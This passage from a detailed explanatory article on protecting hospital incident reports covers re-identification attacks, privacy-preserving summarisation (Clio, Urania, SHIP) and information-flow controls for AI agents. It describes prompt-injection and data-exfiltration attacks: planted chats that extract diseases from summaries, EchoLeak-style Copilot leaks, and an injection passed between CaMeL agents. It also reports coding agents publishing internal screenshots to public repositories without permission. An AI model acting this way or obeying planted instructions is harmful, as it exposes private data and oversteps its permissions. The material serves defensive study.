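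In the midwife's report, the first attack might lead the second model to change "broke her wrist" to "was injured". The next attack might use the student's role, so the model would change "a student midwife" to "a trainee". After another round, the report could read: "In 2025 a trainee who had stopped taking medication fainted during an operation and was injured." This protects the student, but the researcher no longer learns that the case involved epilepsy.

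Staab and colleagues tested the method on the comments of 426 Reddit users. From the original text, GPT-4 correctly inferred 86.7% of the personal details that human labellers had recorded, such as age, occupation and location. A commercial redaction tool from Microsoft reduced this to 66.3%, and five rounds of adversarial rewriting reduced it to 41.6%. Five rounds of rewriting without the attacker's feedback gave less protection than two rounds with it.

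The rewriting was best at removing the most specific facts. After three rounds, GPT-4 could infer the right city in 1.3% of cases and the right country in 46.1%, which is reasonable because knowing someone's country still leaves millions of candidates. Human raters gave the text 0.79 out of 1 for keeping its meaning after one round and 0.67 after three, compared with 0.47 for Microsoft's tool.

Extra rounds do not always help. Jeon and colleagues adapted this method to written security policies, and in their tests GPT-4.1-nano removed 64.1% of the sensitive facts with one rewrite and 61.7% with two.

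Web search makes the defence harder, because a detail that reveals little by itself may lead to somebody's page. Li, Wen and Li (2026), in *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification*, used 53 of Anthropic's interviews that an earlier attack had linked to a person or small group. Their system, AURA, begins with a web-search attack that lists the identifying details in each interview. It then uses adversarial rewriting to find the passages that reveal those details, and writes several replacements for each passage. It chooses the replacement that reveals least, or the more useful one if two are equally safe.

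| Method | Identified by GPT-5.1 (of 53) | By GPT-5.4-mini | By Gemini 3 Flash | Useful information kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masking names and similar items (Presidio) | 26 | 40 | 27 | 95.6% |
| One rewrite, detailed instructions | 24 | 33 | 23 | 96.5% |
| One rewrite, short instructions | 12 | 18 | 11 | 87.0% |
| Staab and colleagues' method | 11 | 12 | 10 | 66.3% |
| AURA (with the model Qwen3.5-35B-A3B) | 2 | 7 | 2 | 76.1% |
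| Differentially private word replacement, ε = 10 per word | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.0% |

The last column shows the share of 4,758 pairs of facts that a grading model could still recover from the text. Each pair links a fact about the interviewee to something they said. Li and colleagues wanted to preserve these pairs because researchers often need to know what kind of person holds a view.

AURA was safer and more useful than the older method. It was safer mainly because of which details it hid. When Li and colleagues restricted a GPT-4.1 version of AURA to the same eight attributes as the older method, the attackers identified 8, 14 and 10 people, about as many as with the older method. To make its reports safer, the hospital should therefore find out which details in them identify people. The restricted version still kept 72.7% of the useful information, compared with 66.3% for the older method,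 so the gain in usefulness seems to come mainly from how AURA rewrites the passages it has marked. The detailed instructions probably did worse than the short ones because they also specified what the model should preserve.

Differential privacy stopped every attack but made the text useless, even though its setting of ε = 10 per word is a far weaker guarantee than the 0.05 per query in the earlier example of noisy counts.

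Other defences change the facts. Wen and Li replaced identifying details with plausible false ones in 143 interviews where at least one of their attackers could identify the person interviewed, and the attackers' average success rate fell from 75.1% to 34.2%. Some attackers noticed the contradictions but dismissed them as transcription errors and still named the right person. *Anonpsy* (2026), a system for psychiatric case histories, alters the events of a patient's story while keeping its clinical structure, because ordinary rewriting by a language model left the story too recognisable. Neither approach suits incident reports, because researchers who study accidents need to know what really happened.

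Masking the passages that reveal people's identities worked about as well as using false details. Wen and Li trained a small model on records of successful attacks to mark these passages. Masking them changed 2.64% of the characters and reduced the attacks' average success rate to 35.1%, whereas masking names and similar items reduced it only to 62.0%. *GRASP* (2026) trains one small model to attack a text, rewrite it and judge whether the result is still useful. A hospital could run small models like these inside its secure environment.

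### What a failed attack shows

If nobody identifies the student midwife, the hospital has learned only that these attackers, with this knowledge and budget, failed. In 1972, Anderson drew a similar conclusion about attempts to break into computers.

A different model might have succeeded. Ko and colleagues gave two agents slightly altered copies of two film ratings and asked which of 1,000 Netflix users they came from. GPT-5 found the right user 79.2% of the time, compared with 53.3% for Claude 4.5 and 56.0% to 60.2% for an older hand-designed algorithm. The average attacker succeeded on 62.0% of Wen and Li's 143 interviews with the names masked, but at least one attacker succeeded on 85.3% of them. The hospital should use several attackers and hold back a report if any of them succeeds. At least one should be a model that wasn't used in the rewriting, because the rewriting has already removed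 whatever its own attacker could find.

Luck also matters, because an agent searches differently on each run. An attack that works 30% of the time has a 70% chance of failing in a single run and a 24% chance of failing in all of four independent runs.

A model may also refuse to name someone it could identify. When Wen and Li instructed their attackers not to identify anyone, the average success rate dropped to 21.6%. But in 37% of the cases where a model then named nobody, its search results had contained the right name. A real attacker would leave out the instruction or use a model that does not refuse. The hospital should check the search logs and treat a refusal as a test that was not run.

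Even a thorough test measures only what attackers can do at the time it is run. GPT-4.1 Mini, released in April 2025, identified 26.6% of the 143 masked interviews, and GPT-5.6 Terra, released 15 months later, identified up to 79.0% of them. Attackers also gain more public information to search over time. In the seventh case that Li examined, the scientist's paper was probably still under review, and its publication could make the match easy.

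Repairing a faulty filter does not recall text that other people have already copied, so the hospital needs a safety margin at the time of release. If an attacker with a colleague's knowledge narrows a report to three people, the hospital should rewrite or withhold it, even if the attacker never settles on a name. If the hospital repeats the test when stronger models appear and a released report fails, it can stop sending that report to new recipients and warn the people in it.

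## Summarising many records without exposing one

The researcher also wants a summary of what tends to go wrong across all 10,000 reports. A sentence such as "staff often confused two strengths of morphine" exposes nobody if it is based on 400 reports. But a sentence could expose someone if it includes a detail found in only one report, such as a chapel organ.

AI companies face the same problem when they study how people use their chatbots, and most of the research on it uses chat logs. Some systems rely on language models to leave out private details and check the result. Others add random noise, so that no single record can change the result much.

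### How Clio summarises conversations

Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe a system that Anthropic built to study conversations with its Claude models without having staff read them. Anthropic now calls it Anthropic Insights. Applied to the hospital's reports, it would work like this:

1. A small model reads one report at a time and answers a fixed question about it, such as "What went wrong?", leaving out private details. The answer is called a *facet*. For Mr Webb's report it might be "A patient received ten times the prescribed dose of morphine."
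2. Software converts each facet into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and groups facets with similar numbers into clusters.
3. The software drops every cluster that has too few conversations or comes from too few accounts.
4. A larger model reads a sample of facets from each remaining cluster, along with some from neighbouring clusters for contrast. It writes a title and a short summary, again leaving out private details.
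5. Another model rates the privacy of each summary from 1 to 5, and the system removes those rated 1 or 2.

Processing 100,000 conversations this way cost about $49. On 19,476 artificial chats with known topics, Clio recovered the right categories with 94% accuracy.

Anthropic's later advice to outside researchers is more cautious about what the clusters mean. A model asked to name a problem in every conversation will do so even where there was none, so the hospital should allow the answer "nothing notable". The summaries tend to overstate harm, and two runs on the same data produce different clusters, so Anthropic recommends fixed categories for measuring how common something is. Clio also cannot report an accident that happened only once, because step 3 removes it.

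Tamkin and colleagues ran Clio on 5,000 real conversations and had a model grade how much private information remained after each stage. They found none in the final summaries. They considered formal privacy guarantees hard to apply to such rich descriptions, so they relied on several imperfect safeguards: the instructions to the two models, the minimum cluster size and the final rating.

Tamkin and colleagues acknowledged that this defence is weaker if the layers fail together. Suppose each of four layers misses one private detail in ten. If the misses are independent, one detail in 10,000 gets through, but if the same conversations defeat every layer, one in ten still does. Their test used ordinary conversations, so it could not show what happens when someone writes conversations to defeat all the layers.

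### Planted conversations

In *Cliopatra*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) ran that test on a local copy of Clio. They took 1,000 chats from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and added one artificial chat that described a patient's age, gender, symptoms and medical history. The attacker knew the age, the gender and one symptom, and wanted to learn which of 47 diseases the patient had. The researchers repeated this for 100 artificial patients.

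The attacker plants chats that resemble the target's, so the software is likely to cluster them together. The planted chats also contain prompt injections for the models that write the facets and summaries. If the minimum cluster size is 50, the attacker plants 49. The cluster then reaches the minimum only if a real chat joins it, and its summary describes the person who wrote that chat. With a minimum of ten, nine false incident reports could expose one real case in the same way.

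The attack can work only if the first layer fails to remove the disease, which happened often. Claude Haiku 3, the small model in the Claude version, left the disease in 49% of the facets.

| Models running Clio | Right if the attacker always guesses | Same, with a model reading the summaries | Patients named if the attacker may abstain | Precision of those answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 71% | 81% | 65% | 98.4% |
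| Gemma | 37% | 44% | 19% | 100% |
| LLaMA | 37% | 42% | 20% | 100% |
| Claude | 34% | 39% | 17% | 100% |

Someone who never saw the summaries could correctly guess the disease from the age, gender and symptom 22% of the time. The success rates in the second and third columns include such correct guesses, because the attacker guesses when the summaries don't help. The last two columns show more clearly what leaked.

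The paper's headline figure of "up to 65%" is for Qwen, with an attacker who may abstain. The corresponding figure for Claude, the model Clio's prompts were written for, is 17%. The gap between 34% and 22% also depends on how good the guesser is. With better instructions, the guesser reached 36% and the attack on the Claude version reached 44%. Whichever baseline is used, an attacker who is right about 17 patients in 100, and knows which 17, has still done serious harm.

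In a further test, the secret was a random 24-character access key, which nobody could guess. The attack on the Claude version recovered the key from 56 of 100 chats, although in every chat the user had asked the assistant to reproduce it exactly.

A larger collection makes the attack harder because other chats interfere with it. With the Claude models and an attacker who knew five symptoms, the share of patients exposed fell from 26% among 1,000 chats to 8% among 10,000 and 2% among 100,000. At the largest size, all the answers were correct, compared with 53.2% for guessing from the symptoms. That 2% is two of 100 patients, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2% to 7%.

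Annamalai and colleagues tested the final privacy rating separately. They took 163 summaries from which the attacker had confidently extracted the disease: 77 from the Qwen version, 37 from Gemma, 23 from LLaMA and 26 from Claude. A model of the same family and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each rated every summary. Neither flagged any, and more than half received the top mark for privacy. The reasons given in the ratings were that the summaries contained no names or places and that age and gender are common details. That reasoning may hold if the reader is a stranger, but the attacker already knew whom the summary described, which a rater cannot determine from the text.

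Human reviewers might notice a summary about one patient. Annamalai and colleagues therefore wrote a second version of the attack that hides the disease in a seemingly harmless request on another subject, though they did not test it on human reviewers. Against the Claude models, this version exposed 25% of patients, almost as many as the undisguised version, and only about 15% of the summaries mentioned an age, gender or symptom.

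These experiments show that the layers can fail together, but they don't measure the risk to people who use Claude. The target's chat was always in the data, the attacker knew the system's settings, and Haiku 3 dates from 2024. Annamalai and colleagues argue that similar systems at OpenAI, Microsoft and Google have comparable weaknesses, but they did not attack those systems. OpenAI's system sorts chats into fixed labels, which gives an attacker much less room to extract text with a planted instruction.

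### Anthropic's pilot and the test by Imperial College London

In a pilot, Anthropic (2026) let three outside groups design studies of Claude conversations: Stanford's Social and Language Technologies Lab, Oxford's Human Information Processing Lab, and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Each study covered about 250,000 conversations. The researchers tried their questions on WildChat first and never saw a Claude conversation. Anthropic's staff read every cluster summary before sharing it, and removed or edited 1.8% to 3.3% of them, depending on the study.

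Anthropic then gave the results and its written threat model to a privacy group at Imperial College London. The group had two weeks and $1,000 of Claude credits, with more available, to identify someone or break the threat model in another way. It identified nobody, but it linked one cluster to a popular open-source project because the summary had kept some of the project's distinctive wording. Anthropic did not count this as a breach, since the link exposed no person or organisation. It still plans to raise the minimum cluster size substantially and to run the same linking test on future releases.

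The threat model covers four harms: linking a person to their use of Claude, learning a sensitive fact about that person, learning a sensitive fact about a small group, and exposing an organisation's private activity. Narrowing a cluster down to a few real people can count as a success for the attacker. In this threat model, the attacker knows how the system works and has the most capable AI models, but works only from published results.

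Anthropic judged it possible but impractical for an attacker to plant conversations. It publishes a study's dates only afterwards, so the attacker would not know when to plant them or what the researchers were asking. The conversations would also have to be selected by random sampling, form a tight enough cluster and pass automated and human review.

The sampling is a strong obstacle to an attacker. Suppose a study includes one conversation in 1,000 (an invented figure). An attacker would need to plant about 49,000 conversations to get 49 into the sample. The target's own conversation would still have only a 1 in 1,000 chance of being included, however many the attacker planted.

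Annamalai and colleagues reply that the pilot gives people outside Anthropic the means and a motive to plant conversations. A researcher knows the question before the study runs, and the researcher's acquaintances might too. Anthropic's threat model covers someone who plants conversations blindly and a researcher who designs a malicious study, but not a researcher who helps to plant conversations. Annamalai and colleagues also cite reports of malicious actors using many automated accounts, and say an audit should assume a stronger attacker than the one who seems most practical today.

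Their reply answers the point about not knowing the question, but not the one about the target being sampled. The Imperial test does not settle the dispute either, because its testers received finished results and could not plant anything. It is good evidence that these summaries are hard to link to people, at least for outsiders with two weeks to try.

Most of Anthropic's reasons don't apply to the hospital. It would summarise all 10,000 reports, so the target's report is certain to be included. Its staff can file reports at any time, and a colleague could easily know five details about a patient. The hospital's one advantage is that its staff cannot create new employees the way an attacker creates chatbot accounts. If it requires each cluster to contain reports from 50 different members of staff, and leaves out anonymous reports, one person cannot fill a cluster.

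### A limit on what one record can change

Differential privacy, the limit behind the earlier example of noisy counts, has an exact definition. Let M be a process with some randomness in it, such as one that adds noise to counts. M satisfies *(ε, δ)-differential privacy* if, for every two datasets D and D′ that differ by one record, and every set S of possible outputs,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

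This sets a numerical limit on how much releases with and without one patient's records can differ, which is the comparison the EDPB describes. The limit must hold for every such pair of datasets, including those that contain planted records.

The term δ allows for a small chance that the e^ε limit fails. A process that published each report in full with probability δ would satisfy the definition. With 10,000 reports, δ therefore has to be far below 1 in 10,000.

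The table shows what different values of ε permit when δ is zero. For an output that would have a 1 in 1,000 chance of appearing without Mrs Hall's report, the third column gives the highest possible chance with the report included. The last column shows how sure an observer could become that her report is in the data, starting from even odds.

| ε | e^ε | Highest chance with the report | Observer's certainty, at most |
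|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 1.04 | 1.04 in 1,000 | 51% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 2.7 in 1,000 | 73% |
| 5 | 148 | 148 in 1,000 | 99.3% |
| 25 | 72 billion | No limit | Practically 100% |

At ε = 1, including the report can make a revealing output a few times more likely. At ε = 25, the definition allows including it to raise that output's probability from almost zero to one.

### How Urania applies the limit to text

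A model that reads reports and writes a summary directly cannot meet this definition in any obvious way, because one unusual report might change the wording completely. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Urania*, a system from Google, solved this by putting noisy counts between the conversations and the summary:

1. A model and other software convert each conversation into numbers, one conversation at a time.
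2. A differentially private clustering method chooses the centres of the clusters, with enough noise that no single conversation can move them much. Software assigns each conversation to its nearest centre.
3. The software adds noise to the size of each cluster and skips those that seem too small.
4. In each remaining cluster, a model picks up to five keywords for each of a sample of conversations, from a fixed list of about 200. The software counts the keywords and adds noise to every count.
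5. A model writes the summary from the most frequent keywords alone. It does not see the conversations.

The noise in step 4 is a random whole number x, drawn with probability proportional to e^(−ε|x|/5). Adding or removing one report changes at most five counts, each by 1. Each of these changes alters the probability of any noisy result by a factor of at most e^(ε/5), so five alter it by at most e^ε, the limit in the definition. The noise in steps 2 and 3 has its own values of ε, and the total is their sum.

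The calculation holds however the model chooses keywords. If an incident report contains a prompt injection, the model may pick five wrong keywords for that report, but the noise is already large enough to cover any five. The model in step 5 receives only a list such as "morphine, wrong dose, chart", so it cannot reveal Mr Webb's name, and nothing it writes can leak more about the reports than the list already does.

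So the model can be untrusted, but the software must process each report separately, enforce the limit of five keywords and generate the noise correctly. The model must not carry anything over from the reports to the summary. The keyword list must come from public material or from a method that also uses noise, because a list copied from the reports could include "chapel organ".

A differentially private summary can still be wrong. For example, someone who files 200 false reports about an infusion pump can make such pumps look like a leading cause of accidents.

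### Testing Urania, and what the noise costs

Annamalai and colleagues also attacked a simplified version of Urania, with δ set to 1 in 100,000. They made it as vulnerable as the guarantee allowed, for example by putting all the possible diseases on the keyword list and keeping small clusters. The table gives the precision of an attacker who may abstain:

| Models | Clio | Urania, ε = 50 | Urania, ε = 25 |
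|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 100% | 100% | 51% |
| Gemma | 100% | 71% | 15% |
| LLaMA | 100% | 58% | 35% |
| Claude | 100% | 65% | 48% |

At ε = 25 the attacker can no longer rely on the answers, because noise can put an unrelated disease into the summary. The protection is much better than the formal limit of 72 billion suggests. That limit covers the worst possible attack, and this one may be far from the worst. Annamalai and colleagues chose such high values of ε to allow a comparison with Clio's privacy rating, and consider them inadequate for real use. Kairouz worked on both this test and *Urania*, so the test is not fully independent.

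In an earlier experiment, Liu and colleagues tried to detect whether one sensitive chat was among the inputs to a simplified Clio. Their attack did little better than chance, scoring 0.58 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. But a different attack later extracted diseases from Clio, which shows why the formal limit still matters.

The noise makes the summaries much less useful. Liu and colleagues measured how many of the topics found by the simplified Clio also appeared in Urania's summaries. The totals below add up the ε values for clustering, cluster sizes, keyword counts and building the keyword list:

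| Total ε | Share of topics covered |
|---|---|
| No noise | 0.907 |
| 17 | 0.723 |
| 14 | 0.461 |
| 8 | 0.271 |
| 5 | 0.078 |

Liu and colleagues call the last setting "high privacy", although e^5 still allows a factor of about 148. Most of the loss came from the clustering, which produced about 3,700 clusters at the weakest setting and only 300 at the strongest.

The remaining summaries can also be vague or wrong. When a user asked whether the assistant spoke Russian, the simplified Clio summarised the chat's topic as Russian language support, while Urania gave "AI-Powered Applications and Open Source Technology". Urania's keyword list may have had no entry for Russian. Models preferred Urania's summaries in 62% to 70% of direct comparisons, but when they scored the summaries separately, both systems averaged below 1.4 out of 5. The hospital should ask someone who knows the reports to judge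 whether a summary is useful.

### More records and better questions

The noise needed for a given ε does not grow with the number of records, so it distorts results from large collections much less. If the hospital used ε = 0.04 for a single count, the noise would typically be about 35. That would obscure the count of 13 patients who fell on ward 7 after a wrong dose, but it would hardly affect a count of 600,000.

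Google has used Urania at that scale. Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses*, studied 2.1 million Gemini conversations about creating and editing images. They reported roughly 800 clusters and the answers to 21 yes/no questions about how people used the tool, with a total ε of at most 0.04 and δ of zero. The clusters were specific enough to be informative, with titles such as "Refining Room and Floor Plan Layouts". The noise prevented precise comparisons of how complex people's language was.

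This guarantee means that one conversation can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most 1.04. Tucker-Ray and colleagues state that it makes it impossible for a prompt injection to get the model to reveal sensitive data, which is strictly a stronger claim, but the difference doesn't matter for most purposes.

The hospital cannot collect millions of reports, but it can use its ε more carefully. Chen, Ni and colleagues (2026) point out in *SHIP* that clusters mix several features, so a researcher may learn that falls and sedatives are both common without learning how often they occur together. In SHIP, a model chooses the columns of a table based on the questions the researcher wants to answer. For the hospital, the columns might be the type of accident, the cause, the type of ward and the harm done.

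SHIP then builds a list of categories for each column. Some come from the data, if enough records mention them to stand out from the noise. A model suggests others from general knowledge, which reveals nothing about the records because the model does not use them. The system then measures how the columns relate, adding noise, and generates an artificial table with similar patterns in which no row describes a real accident.

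The researcher can ask any number of questions about this table, because further analysis of a differentially private result reveals nothing more about the records. The hospital has to ration yes/no answers. On questions about WildChat with definite answers, SHIP was on average 12.7 percentage points more accurate than the best earlier private method. It did poorly on questions about long sequences of changing topics, because such sequences do not fit well into a table. A researcher who wants to know how a series of small mistakes led to an accident would have the same difficulty.

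### Protecting a person instead of a record

Each of these values of ε applies to a single record. If a patient appears in several reports, each report adds to what the summary can reveal about them. With ε = 1 for each report and δ of zero, the limit for a patient with six reports is a factor of e^6, or about 403. Even with Google's ε of 0.04, the limit is a factor of about 55 for someone with 100 conversations in the data.

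Liu and colleagues list protection for whole users as an open problem for Urania. The usual solution is to treat all of one person's data as a single unit. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025), a practical guide, describes this as a natural choice when each person's data is already on their own device. Incident reports are harder to divide by person because one report may concern a patient, a nurse and the colleague who filed it. The hospital could use at most three reports for each patient and triple the noise, but a nurse who appears in 60 reports would still be poorly protected.

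*Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues, 2025) describes a system built by Google in which the model that reads the data is also hidden from the company's own staff. Phones encrypt data before uploading it and attach a policy that lists which programs may process it and with what ε. A key service releases the decryption keys only to those programs, and both the service and the programs run inside trusted execution environments. A model sorts each upload into categories, the software wipes the model's working state before the next upload, and only totals with added noise leave the system. Google has used this to find out what topics people record with its Recorder app.

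The policy does not have to specify the model's instructions, because the noise protects each upload whatever an analyst asks the model to do. The protected unit is also one upload here, although Cheu and colleagues plan to group uploads by person and period. The system does not yet protect against leaks through program timing, the length of encrypted data or memory access patterns.

Cheu and colleagues also show that planted data can make an ordinary statistic leak private information, even with no language model involved. Their software limits how many categories one upload may count towards, and a sensible choice for that limit is the 83rd percentile of the number of categories per upload. Suppose Alice's upload belongs either to one category or to that one and a second, embarrassing one. An attacker mixes it with 82 fake uploads that belong to one category and 17 that belong to two. When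 the software sorts the 100 category counts, the 83rd is 1 if Alice's upload belongs to one category and 2 if it belongs to both, so the limit reveals whether hers is in the embarrassing category. Google therefore adds noise to the limit as well.

The hospital should base the summary on noisy counts and could add a minimum group size as an extra precaution. It could write its own list of 200 keywords, let the model pick up to five for each report, use at most three reports per patient, and count the keywords across the whole collection without clustering. With ε = 1 for each patient, the noise in each count would typically be about 21. A cause that appears in 400 reports would still stand out, but one that appears in ten would be lost in the noise.

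The summary would also leave out the accident with the chapel organ. A better method wouldn't help, because any summary that reliably reported a single accident would break the limit. If the researcher needs to learn about rare accidents, the hospital has to redact and release the individual reports and accept the greater risk.

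## Controlling what an agent can send and where

Adding noise to a summary protects patients only if the agent sends no other information about them, for example in an email, link, file or search query.

*PixelLeak*, a September 2026 report by the security company Glow, describes coding agents that put more than 13,000 internal images from over 300 organisations on public pages of GitHub, where programmers store and review code. Developers had asked the agents to change how some software looked and to show reviewers the result. GitHub accepted images for a review only through a web browser, but the agents worked from a command line. So some of them created a public repository, a project folder that anyone can open, and posted the screenshots there.

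One set of screenshots showed a utility company's billing records. In 93% of the cases, the repository was in an employee's own account, so a company that checked only its official account would have missed it. At one software vendor, more than a dozen agents saved the method as a reusable skill within a week, and they uploaded over a thousand screenshots and recordings.

When Glow recreated the task in its lab, the agent reasoned that reviewers could not see pictures stored in a private repository, so it made a public one. Its explanation did not mention who else could see the pictures. Mynavi News' *AIエージェントがスクショ1万3000枚を公開リポジトリにアップロード* (2026) reports that GitHub added a way to attach pictures from the command line on 1 September, and that Glow has not said how it counted the images or whether outsiders copied any.

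Attackers have exploited the same variety of exits. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, described how an outsider could steal data through Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, by emailing an employee. The attack worked once Copilot processed the email, without the employee clicking on anything. Copilot already had a detector for injected instructions and a filter for outside links (*EchoLeak*, 2025).

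Infosecurity Magazine's *Three Zero-Click Vulnerabilities Discovered in Microsoft 365 Copilot* describes three more routes that the same research team found a year later. An email could make Copilot put confidential text into the web address of an image, and Microsoft's search engine Bing then sent the text to the attacker's server by fetching the image. Copilot could also create a Word or Excel file containing such an address, which Microsoft's background software opened. The third route used Python code that got past the network limits of Copilot's sandbox. Microsoft had fixed all three by mid-November 2026, and the researchers knew of no customers harmed.

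In the Bing and document attacks, other software made the request that carried the data out, so a hospital that watched only its agent's email program would have missed both attacks.

### Labels and the check before each call

*Information-flow control* tracks where data came from and who may receive it, so that software can block a forbidden transfer without understanding the text. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, apply it to agents in a Microsoft system called FIDES. Each piece of data carries a label with two parts:

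- *Confidentiality* is the set of people who may read the data.
- *Integrity* is either "trusted" or "untrusted". Data is untrusted if an attacker could have written or changed it.

When the agent combines two pieces of data, the result keeps only the readers whom both labels allow, and it is trusted only if both pieces were. For readers R and trust level t,

(R₁, t₁) combined with (R₂, t₂) = (R₁ ∩ R₂, the lower of t₁ and t₂)

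If one report is restricted to the safety officer and the pharmacist, and another to the safety officer and the ward manager, only the safety officer may read a text based on both.

Nobody can reliably tell which parts of the input a language model used to write a particular sentence. The software therefore assumes the model used all of its *context*, meaning the text it has received so far, and gives whatever the model writes the combined label of that text.

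An agent acts by asking ordinary software to run a *tool*, such as a program that sends email. The software runs a tool that can send data out or change something only if every recipient is permitted to read the data and the decision to use the tool depends only on trusted data.

Suppose the hospital's safety officer asks the agent to summarise report 212 and email the summary to the ward manager. Someone has planted an instruction in the report for the agent to send the full text to an outside address.

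| Step | Who may read the agent's context | Trusted? | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| The safety officer makes the request | Anyone | Yes | No check needed |
| The agent reads report 212 | Safety officer and ward manager | No, because any member of staff can file a report | Allowed |
| The agent tries to email the report to the outside address | Unchanged | No | Blocked by both rules |
| The agent tries to email the summary to the ward manager | Unchanged | No | Blocked by the trust rule |

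The software stops the attack in the third row however persuasive the planted sentence is. It would also stop a tampered model, like those that Meier and colleagues trained, from sending an outsider a harmless-looking message that hides a patient's name, because the label depends on what the model has read, not what it writes. But the software also blocks the job that the safety officer asked for, as the last row shows.

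If the hospital dropped the trust rule and kept only the rule about readers, the report would still not reach the outside address, but a planted instruction could make the agent send misleading emails to people inside the hospital.

Labels would also have prevented the PixelLeak uploads if every upload had gone through the check. The check would have blocked sending staff-only screenshots to a public repository, whatever the agent's reasons for uploading them. But an agent that can run any command on an employee's laptop can avoid a check that covers only certain tools, so such a check does not meet Anderson's requirement that every access go through the monitor.

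The agent's answers need checking too. By default, Costa and colleagues treat answers to the user as harmless and check only tool calls, although their design can also check answers. The attacks on Copilot show why the hospital should check answers, or at least remove links and images from them.

FIDES guarantees *explicit secrecy*, meaning that confidential data does not flow directly into something an unauthorised person can see. This is weaker than noninterference, because an observer may still learn about the data from the agent's choices. Suppose a tool downloads a pump maker's latest safety notice and takes no input. If the agent uses it only after a pump has failed, the maker can infer the failure from the download, even though the request contains no confidential data. The guarantee also does not cover leaks through timing or message length. Girrens and Wang prevent some of these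 leaks in SPA by giving any step that depends on a confidential condition the label of that condition.

### Why labels spread, and how to hide data from the planner

Labels in a conversation can only become stricter. Once the agent has read report 212, everything it does later in the conversation carries that report's label. If it then reads a report with no readers in common, it can no longer send anything to anyone. *APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026) proves that reading more data cannot remove this block, because new data can only narrow the set of readers or lower the level of trust.

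FIDES slows this spread by keeping restricted data away from the *planner*, the model that chooses the next tool. When a tool returns data that would tighten the context's label, the software stores the data in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name. If the task requires interpreting the data, the planner can pass the variable to a *quarantined* model, which has no tools. That model's answer goes into another variable with the appropriate label. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) traces this arrangement to the *dual LLM pattern*, which Willison proposed in 2023.

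The safety officer's request now works:

1. The agent fetches report 212, and the software stores it as #report.
2. The planner asks the quarantined model to summarise #report. The software stores the answer as #summary.
3. The planner calls the email tool, with the ward manager as the recipient and #summary as the message.
4. The software checks that the choice of tool and recipient came from a trusted context, and that the ward manager may read #summary. The hospital's rule for this tool allows an untrusted message body, so the email goes out.

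The planted sentence reaches only the quarantined model, which cannot send email. It could still ruin the summary, for instance by making the model return an empty one.

Sometimes the planner needs information from the report to choose a step. For example, if it should alert the children's ward only when a child was hurt, the quarantined model can return "yes" or "no", and the planner receives only that word. FIDES records this restricted format in the label, so a policy can accept one bit from an untrusted report while rejecting free text, which could carry a new instruction.

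Costa and colleagues measured the benefit on AgentDojo, a set of 97 simulated tasks with 36 planted attacks, on which Girrens and Wang also tested SPA. The table shows the percentage of tasks that agents using GPT-4o completed when nobody was attacking them:

| Agent | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack (workplace chat) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no checks | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
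| Ordinary agent with label checks | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES with label checks | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

Hiding the data recovered some of the lost usefulness, except in the travel tasks. There the policy let most tools run in an untrusted context, so the ordinary agent lost nothing, while GPT-4o sometimes mishandled the variables. FIDES did better with OpenAI's reasoning model o1, scoring 68% on the travel tasks. Both models are old, and newer ones probably handle variables better. But some failures were intended, because several banking tasks asked the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the policy forbids.

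Without checks, 152 attacks succeeded against the ordinary agent, and 21 succeeded against FIDES because the planner could open the variables. With checks, none succeeded against FIDES by Costa and colleagues' count. AgentDojo had counted three, which they reclassified after inspecting them by hand. Their reasons for such changes included cases where the policy had allowed the attacker's message. The result also depends on correct labels. Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it, so the labels relied on advance knowledge of where the attacks would be. A hospital would have to work out for itself which fields an attacker might use.

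### Planning before reading

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025, separates planning from reading more strictly. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) explains how it works. The planner sees only the user's request and descriptions of the tools and data, and writes a complete Python program before anything runs. An interpreter runs the program and passes any untrusted text to a quarantined model. The interpreter also records where each value came from and who may receive it, and checks these records against a policy before each tool call. A planted instruction can affect which branch of the program runs, but it cannot add a step.

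*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stops nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo while completing a comparable share of tasks. However, *CaMeLoT* (2026) criticises CaMeL's policies for being local in time, which makes it awkward to state a rule about a whole series of actions, such as the hospital's limit of 50 redacted reports.

The protection can also fail when one agent gives work to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each with its own CaMeL. One read a database, one sent messages and one coordinated the other two. They asked the system to send a coworker a summary of some job applications. The database contained a planted instruction to email the applicants' data to an outside address.

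The database agent and the coordinator treated this text as untrusted data, and neither changed its plan. But the coordinator then pasted the summary, including the planted instruction, into its request to the messaging agent. The messaging agent treated the coordinator as its user and trusted the whole request, so its planner followed the instruction and added a step to email the attacker.

Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by sending instructions and data through separate channels, so that data keeps its label when it reaches the next agent. They compared the designs on a multi-agent version of AgentDojo. Attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with a separate CaMeL for each agent, and 0.0% with the new design. The flaw therefore mattered little against the benchmark's attacks, but an attacker who knows how the agents are connected can target it directly. The new design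 completed fewer tasks, though the loss was modest for the strongest models. These experiments used no policies on data, so they tested whether an attacker could change the agents' actions but not whether permitted actions leaked anything.

The hospital group would face the same risk if an agent at one site could ask an agent at another for help. Even if each agent enforced its labels perfectly, the text of the request might have no labels attached.

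### Stored data and blocked actions

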